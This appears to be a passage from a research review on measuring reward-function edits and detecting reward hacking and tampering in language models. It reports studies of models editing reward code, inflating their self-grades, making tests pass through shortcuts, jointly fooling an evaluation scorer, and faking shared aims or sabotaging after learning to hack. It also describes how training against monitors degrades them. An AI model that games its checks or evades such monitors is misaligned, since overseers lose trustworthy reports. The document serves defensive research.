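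EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of possible returns. Large potentials can produce rewards in the thousands when the best and worst policies differ by only 1, and the bound is then too loose to rule out the worst policy. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two functions that rank policies alike in every environment. One example is the printing press with rewards of 1 for surviving a run and 0.5 for breaking, compared before and after a swap.

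Skalse and colleagues object that nobody has proved a bound on the loss for DARD, that its canonical form may not rank policies as the original reward function does, and that rewards for impossible steps can still affect it. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps have a positive DARD distance there, even though all policies are equally good under each.

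*STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance most similar to them. Other choices for the size and distance measures raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one poor choice lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

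The guarantees apply to exact calculations with finitely many states. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, and they got 0.90 instead of 0 for a copy that differed from the original only by shaping. A function with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the reversed original 1.71. These estimates are in the right order, but a developer who rejected every edit scoring above 0.5 would have rejected the harmless shaping edit too.

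### When most steps are missing from the data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC removes shaping less reliably when the data lack some of the steps between states. Many steps can be missing because they are impossible. For example, a robot that moves one cell at a time on a 100-cell grid can make fewer than 400 different moves, although the grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells. In the paper's simulations, every step among eight states had a reward of 1 plus random potential shaping, so the canonical reward should always have been 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonical reward was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The error arises because the usual estimate divides each sum of rewards by the number of steps in a complete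 dataset, so the shaping potentials no longer cancel when some steps are missing.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), an alternative to EPIC and DARD, takes most of its averages over steps that follow one another in the data. It adds four more averages to cancel the potentials that remain. If the only missing steps are ones that don't follow the environment's normal course, its worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

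Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the functions of known origin that were closest to it. With game scores from StarCraft II as rewards, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, DARD 69.5% and EPIC 67.4%. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. They did not test STARC distances, because they think the value functions take too much computation.

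### What an audit needs

To audit an edit by measuring the distance between the original and edited reward functions, a developer must be able to evaluate both on any chosen step. All four distances also depend on the discount factor, because reward shaping depends on it.

| Distance | What else it needs | Edits with a distance of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for steps between arbitrary states | Potential shaping, positive scaling |
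| DARD | A model of the environment | At least the same edits |
| STARC | Samples from the environment and the values of one policy | The same edits and successor redistribution |
| SRRD | Observed steps, with few gaps along normal routes | Potential shaping, positive scaling |

The result of a comparison can depend on the choice of sample. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true function in their maze except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. A policy that moves at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does, so a sample drawn from either may miss the difference.

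| Steps sampled from | Distance of Mirage from the true function |
|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

With random sampling, Mirage looked closer to the true reward function than any of the four learned functions did. Yet a policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30, about as bad as the worst policy trained on a learned function. Sampling from a mixture of expert and random moves revealed the edit, because the expert gets past the wall and the random moves then lead away from the goal.

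The EPIC distance between two reward functions can be small even if they differ greatly in a rarely sampled state. Suppose an edit adds 20 to the reward for staying in a state that makes up one in a million sampled steps, and the canonical rewards otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then about 0.9998 and the distance 0.01, but an agent that finds the state can collect an extra 20 at every step. EPIC's bound still holds, but it guarantees nothing useful because $K$ is about a million when the agent spends nearly all its time on a step that the sample almost omits. An auditor who suspects such an edit has to sample the states a capable agent might visit, which are hard to predict without training one.

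A small distance between the edited and original reward functions is reassuring only if the original was good, because an edit that stays close to a flawed function preserves its flaws. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots, and describes flaws in the benchmark rewards. For walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

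### When nobody can read the function

An auditor may be able to observe only the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the developer has not released the reward function. The auditor can then try to infer a reward function from that behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning*, but no amount of data will distinguish between functions that lead to the same behaviour.

How much an agent's behavior reveals about its reward function depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A softmax or maximum-entropy agent reveals its reward function up to shaping and successor redistribution. Skalse and Abate note that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behavior have a STARC distance of 0 from one another. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, since it would run the printing press whether the reward for resting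 it was 1 or 1.4.

If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, the remaining candidates can be as far apart as any two reward functions. For a run of the printing press, the candidates include the original rewards of 4 and 0, as well as rewards of −94 and 294.

The observer also has to assume how rewards lead to behaviour. Suppose a softmax agent has $\beta = 2$, but the observer assumes $\beta = 1$. The inferred gaps between actions are then twice as large as the true ones. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the observer cannot tell whether the reward function has doubled or the agent has become more decisive. Skalse and Abate proved that when the observer assumes a softmax agent, a wrong $\beta$ is the only error about how rewards lead to behaviour that is safe for the ranking. When the observer assumes an optimal agent, any such error risks a wrong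 ranking.

### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Auditors of language models have an unusual advantage because they can often compare a model before and after a stage of training. If that stage used a KL penalty, they can infer an answer's reward from the change in its log-probability, up to an overall scale and a constant shift for each prompt.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *IR³* to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the designers intended. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, needs only answers from the two models. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the later model with four from the earlier one, and trains a separate network to score the later model's answer above the other four. The unknown shift is the same for all five answers, so it cancels.

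Beigi and colleagues tested their reconstruction method on five reward models that they could read, so they could check the result. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. About 90% of the answers in the true function's top 10% were also in the reconstruction's top 10%. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. A judge preferred the new models' answers to the original trained models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

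The next step uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents its input with a small number of active features, to divide each score into contributions from many features of the answer. The auditor supplies some known examples of hacking, and the method flags features that raise the score unusually strongly on them. For a model that had learned to write long answers, it flagged 22 features, including needless elaboration, repetition and caveats. In comparisons between a hacked answer and a clean one, the flagged features score the hacked answer higher 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking, while the original reward alone does so 68% to 72% of the time.

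Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The reconstruction describes how training changed the model, which may differ from what the reward function favours. For example, the random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math use code-like reasoning more often. A network trained to recognise the later model's answers would score that style highly, although the rewards had not favoured it. The reconstruction can also miss a high reward for an action that neither model ever takes, because the answers contain no evidence of that reward, just as samples from the expert almost entirely missed Mirage.

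Beigi and colleagues also need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so an auditor who has not yet thought of a particular hack has no labelled examples for flagging its features.

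## How is meaningful reward tampering detected in trained models?

A record of an agent's actions and rewards doesn't show whether the agent tampered with its reward function, because that depends on what the designers assumed about the function. Designers usually assume, for example, that the agent won't interfere with the function's source code or the human feedback that trains it. They hope that the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually, if these assumptions are true. Everitt and colleagues (2021) define tampering as influencing the reward function by making one of these assumptions false.

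In the formal model, the assumptions are a set of permitted combinations of states and actions. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, this set excludes walking around the user and stepping on either of the two tiles that control the reward settings. An agent that avoids the user has therefore tampered, because it has blocked a correction, even though it has touched nothing. Walking past the user is permitted, so it is not tampering, even though it leads to a change in the agent's reward function.

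Tampering in this sense can improve the reward function. Both settings in the grid world start with the wrong sign, so an agent that steps on each tile once produces the settings the designers want. This still counts as tampering because it breaks their assumption about the tiles. A user can also ruin a reward function with a typing error, without any tampering by the agent.

### Three questions about an edit

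An edit to a trained model's reward therefore raises three separate questions:

1. Does the edit change which behaviour is optimal, or which behaviour training reinforces?
2. Did the agent cause the edit by breaking one of the designers' assumptions?
3. What does the attempt show about the agent, even if the edit was harmless?

Suppose GRPO trains a coding model on groups of four attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is the number of tests it passes out of ten. The table applies the questions to four things the model might do.

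| Edit | Does it change what training reinforces? | Does it break an assumption? | What does it suggest about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a test that expects a wrong answer | Yes, in favour of correct programs | Only if the designers relied on the model to leave the tests alone | Little, if the model reports the repair |
| Double every score | No with GRPO, but yes with some other methods | Yes, unless the model had permission to change the scoring program | It can change the scoring program, and may value the score itself |
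| Raise only its own score | Yes, in favour of tampering | Yes | It may put its score above the task |
| Falsify the grader's input | Yes, although the reward function stays the same | Yes, the assumption that the grader sees the real work | It may misreport its work elsewhere |

Suppose one of the ten tests expects a wrong answer. Two of the four attempts contain a correct program and pass nine tests. The other two contain the same program with an extra line that produces the wrong answer, so they pass all ten. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so training reinforces the extra line. If the model repairs the test for the whole group, the rewards become 10, 10, 9 and 9, and every advantage changes sign. A large effect on training therefore doesn't prove that an edit is harmful. We also need to know whether the edit moved the reward function closer to the intended one.

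Doubling the original scores gives 18, 18, 20 and 20 and leaves the advantages unchanged, but the edit may still be evidence about the model. A hedonistic agent gains from doubling its scores and a realistic one doesn't, so a model that goes to some trouble to double them looks more like the hedonistic agent. The edit could also be an accident, since an ignorant agent is indifferent to it and might make it while doing something else. In either case, a model that can double every score can probably also raise its own score alone, which GRPO would reinforce.

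A model that falsifies the grader's input doesn't change the reward function, so the distance between the function before and after is zero. Developers can detect this tampering only by checking whether the rewards used in training match the quality of the work.

### Experiments with language models

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues showed that language models can alter files that define a reward function. According to Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, those files played no part in actual training. The edits therefore couldn't reinforce any behavior, and the experiment is mainly evidence of what the models could and would do.

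A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), examines the effects of hacks that training does reinforce. According to the summary in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), it found that models that learn to hack their rewards in production training environments can become misaligned more broadly. They may pretend to share their developers' aims, cooperate with malicious actors or attempt sabotage. So even a hack that does little damage to one coding task can be a reason for concern.

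*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* separates the effect of control over the reward from ordinary overconfidence. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In a second condition, the models also graded their own answers, but the grades did not affect the reward. In a third, the reward was the model's own grade.

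When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while their external score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The training method compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones, so once nearly every grade is close to 1, the model has almost nothing left to learn from.

The models' self-grades for summaries exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 when the self-grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the inflation. An inflated grade is therefore weak evidence that a model is aiming at reward. It is also debatable whether the models tampered, because the researchers had given them control of the reward. Training was much more clearly affected, because it reinforced high grades instead of good summaries. A model can still do the task well while inflating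 its grades, however, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got about 75% of the answers right.

Hahm and colleagues studied a language model that influences its reward function without editing anything. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two of the language model's answers, so the language model affects the reward model's training data. Everitt and colleagues call improper influence on this process *feedback tampering*.

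Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts that contained a common phrase with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answer in each set.

In 41% of these pairs, only the better answer contained the keyword "AI", while in 0.1% only the worse one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. But its choices didn't include the reasons for them, and the reward model learned to prefer the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs.

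Training with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of a car brand and a tendency towards self-preservation. The keyword didn't spread when answers with and without it were about equally good, so the effect depended on the link between keyword and quality.

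Best-of-n sampling also amplified the keyword with four independent reward models, all of which preferred similar answers that lacked it. The language model had no influence on these reward functions, so by Everitt and colleagues' definition it didn't tamper with them, although the outcome was much the same. The experiment provides no evidence about the model's aims, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link into the model, and the process works even if the model doesn't know it is in training. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

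Outside planned experiments, OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation worked together to find a general way to fool or tamper with the evaluation's automated scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Language models as judges

The simplest detector is another language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability of a hack. Quan and colleagues combined parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 answers from six of the datasets. These models had no special training and saw only the task and the answer, including any use of tools.

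The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.960 and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean answers at the standard threshold. GPT-5 Nano reached only 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

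Four of the judges classified 98% to 100% of the reward-tampering examples correctly, but there were only 334 of these. They probably all come from one of the six datasets, which also contributed exactly 334 answers. In that dataset, a model plays an arithmetic game and can either solve the puzzle or alter the program that checks the solution. If the examples do all come from there, the result covers only one, rather obvious kind of tampering. The same four judges correctly classified only 54% to 72% of the examples in which a model interfered with the testing environment, such as its time limits. That category had at most 43 examples.

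The judges also did worse on long transcripts in which an agent uses tools over many turns. On the two datasets of such transcripts, the four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so transcript length may not be the cause. But developers most need a detector that works on transcripts with tool use, because most serious tampering requires tools.

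### Detecting attempts that fail

A model may try to cheat and fail. If it deletes one test but its program still fails another, its reward doesn't rise, so the reward doesn't reinforce the deletion, but the attempt still shows something about the model. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on successful cheating also recognises failed attempts.

Researchers collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. In one version of the task, the model could edit both its program and the visible tests. In the other, it could edit only its program. Hidden tests checked whether the program really worked. Each attempt got two labels. The first is positive if the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a program that just prints the expected outputs. The second is positive only if the files contain a shortcut and the program passes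 the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

Detectors trained on the second label detected successful cheating well. But on problems with editable tests, their AUROC for detecting all shortcuts was only 0.13 to 0.65, and most of them scored shortcuts lower than honest attempts. Their training had counted failed attempts to cheat as negative examples, so they had learned to score these attempts as honest. The same kinds of detector reached 0.96 to 0.998 when trained on the first label.

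The Hacktrace detector learns from the first label. Small classifiers use the internal states that the model already computes while writing code, and the full version adds simple features of the finished files. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 and found 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a delay of about 8 milliseconds. It was less reliable on kinds of cheating that were not in its training data. When the researchers left out all examples of test tampering, its AUROC on that category was only 0.76 to 0.82.

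Jiang and colleagues had encouraged the cheating. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the version with protected tests they explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. They count a solution as a shortcut if it fails the designers' real objective, a program that works in general, so their labels don't depend on whether the model had permission.

Without this encouragement, the rate of shortcuts with protected tests fell from 22% to 0.9%. On this more realistic set of 4,000 attempts, versions of the detector flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the honest attempts and found 70% to 86% of the 37 shortcuts. With editable tests, removing the encouragement did not cause a similar drop, and 19.5% of attempts contained a shortcut. The opportunity to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the wording.

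### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Jiang and colleagues also used their detector during GRPO training, with the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty is itself an edit to the reward function, so it may or may not change what training reinforces.

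Suppose two of four attempts fail without cheating and two pass by cheating, and the detector is always right. Without a penalty, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

A penalty of 0.5 has no effect here because it only rescales the rewards. In a group that also contained an honest success, the penalty would make that success earn more than the cheats, but a cheat would still earn more than an honest failure.

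The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. In one set of training runs, cheats made up 82% of the passing solutions without a penalty, 81% with a penalty of 0.5, 30% with 1 and 3% with 10. The rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because a penalty of 0.5 based on a different detector reduced the share to 53%.

Training on a detector's score can also make the detector worse. Jiang and colleagues tried a penalty based on a detector that used only word frequencies. The detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheats again made up 46% of the passing solutions in training. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far too low once the detector affects the reward. The detector based on internal states remained accurate in these experiments, which lasted up to 360 steps.

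### Other monitors that read internal states

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled text by which version of a model wrote it. They fine-tuned one version on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. A classifier then learned to predict the label from features of the model's internal states. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the whole answer and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

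They tested the monitor on versions of three models trained on mixtures of the two datasets, using GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the ground truth. The F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. However, the monitor's training labels depend on which version of a model wrote the answer, so an honest answer from the version trained on hacks is labelled a hack. The monitor may therefore partly detect how a model was trained instead of how it is behaving now.

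In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared a monitor before the model had started to hack. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever cheated in their coding environment, and a version that cheated often after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The environment, based on the setting of the Anthropic study, has a flawed grader that lets a program earn reward without solving the problem. The instructions describe the flaws and tell the model not to exploit them, so a hack clearly breaks the instructions, unlike most hacks in Jiang and colleagues' data.

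Another language model wrote three kinds of solution: ones that exploit a flaw, ones that consider doing so but stay honest, and ones that never consider it. The monitor learned from the original model's internal states as that model processed these texts. Without further training, the monitor distinguished hacking from non-hacking passages in the later model's own text with an AUROC of 0.995.

The monitor also flagged every hacked response in a set of 553, with 14 false alarms. Responses were labeled as hacks based only on their final answers. In ten of the 14 false alarms, a language-model judge found reasoning related to an exploit. In one, the model had decided on an exploit, but the response ended before it produced any code. The monitor was right to flag that response if the aim is to learn what the model is inclined to do, but calling it a false alarm is reasonable if the aim is to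 find corrupted rewards, because it had no effect on the grader.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't score the hardest passages, in which the model merely considers a hack, so the figure of 0.995 doesn't measure how well the monitor distinguishes considering a hack from deciding to use it.

### Looking for two kinds of answer

None of these detectors would reliably find the alignment tampering that Hahm and colleagues studied, because each individual answer can look harmless. They test for it by examining many answers to the same prompt. If a model gives good answers with a bias and worse answers without it, the answers should form two clusters, and the reward model should score one cluster higher.

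Researchers sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and recorded a language model's internal representation of each answer. For each prompt, they divided the answers into a high-reward half and a low-reward half, and used 256 of the 512 answers to find the direction that best separates the two halves. They then projected the other 256 onto this direction and ran a statistical test for more than one peak. At a strict threshold, the test found more than one peak for 50 of the 200 prompts with the tampering model and for two with an ordinary model. The most common pair of words in the 50 prompts was the phrase that triggered the bias.

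The test is much worse at identifying which prompts are affected, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a false-positive rate of 56%. If 1% of prompts trigger the bias, then among 10,000 prompts the test would wrongly flag about 5,500 and correctly flag at most 100, so more than 98% of the flagged prompts would be false positives.

Two clusters can also form for harmless reasons. For example, a model might either solve a maths problem or make a common mistake, and a good reward model should prefer the correct solutions. The test doesn't show whether the preferred cluster reflects better work, an unwanted bias or both.

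### What the labels leave out

Researchers usually classify hacks by what the model exploits. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies both rewriting tests and tampering with rewards as attacks on the environment. Quan and colleagues give reward tampering its own category, but note that their categories don't measure severity. The next table shows how the detectors would label two edits that may be harmless or useful.

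| Detector | What a positive label means | Doubling every score | Repairing a wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges in RH-Detect | The source dataset calls the answer a hack | Probably positive, as a change to the reward code | Depends on the source dataset |
| Hacktrace | The final files contain a shortcut | Not covered, since the model can edit only its program and the tests | Depends on the annotating model |
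| Wilhelm and colleagues | The version trained on hacks wrote the answer | The edit itself makes no difference | The edit itself makes no difference |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | The answer contains a known exploit, or the passage commits to one | Not covered | Not covered |
| Clustering test | The prompt triggers the bias | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these labels separates edits that change what training reinforces from edits that don't, though Hacktrace comes closest. Its annotating model has information about whether an edit weakened the tests. A crude rule that flags every edited test file has an AUROC of 0.92 on problems with editable tests, compared with 0.996 for the full detector, so Hacktrace seems to treat some edits as acceptable. But its definition of test tampering includes changing expected values, which a model would also do to repair a wrong test.

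People disagree about such cases too. A human annotator labeled 305 of Jiang and colleagues' examples without seeing the existing labels, and disagreed with only nine of them. Five of those nine were for edits to a test file that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts.

If a detector treats a legitimate repair as tampering, using its score as a penalty can teach the model to leave broken tests alone. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$ and a detector score of 1, an attempt that repairs a test and passes receives a reward of $1 - 10 = -9$, while an attempt that leaves the test broken and fails receives 0. The opposite mistake is to train a detector only on edits that raised the reward, so that it misses failed tampering attempts and learns nothing about harmless edits.

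Developers can separately measure the effect of an edit by keeping a copy of the original reward function out of the agent's reach, using it to score the same group of attempts again, and comparing the advantages. If the model had doubled every score, GRPO's advantages would be identical, so the developers would know that the edit hadn't affected that update. They would still have to investigate how the model got access to the scoring program.

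Rescoring doesn't reveal falsified inputs, because the copy would read the same false information. To detect them, developers need independent evidence about the work, such as hidden tests. But hidden tests measure only the result. Among the attempts with protected tests in Jiang and colleagues' study, 150 programs contained a shortcut for the visible cases and still passed the hidden ones.
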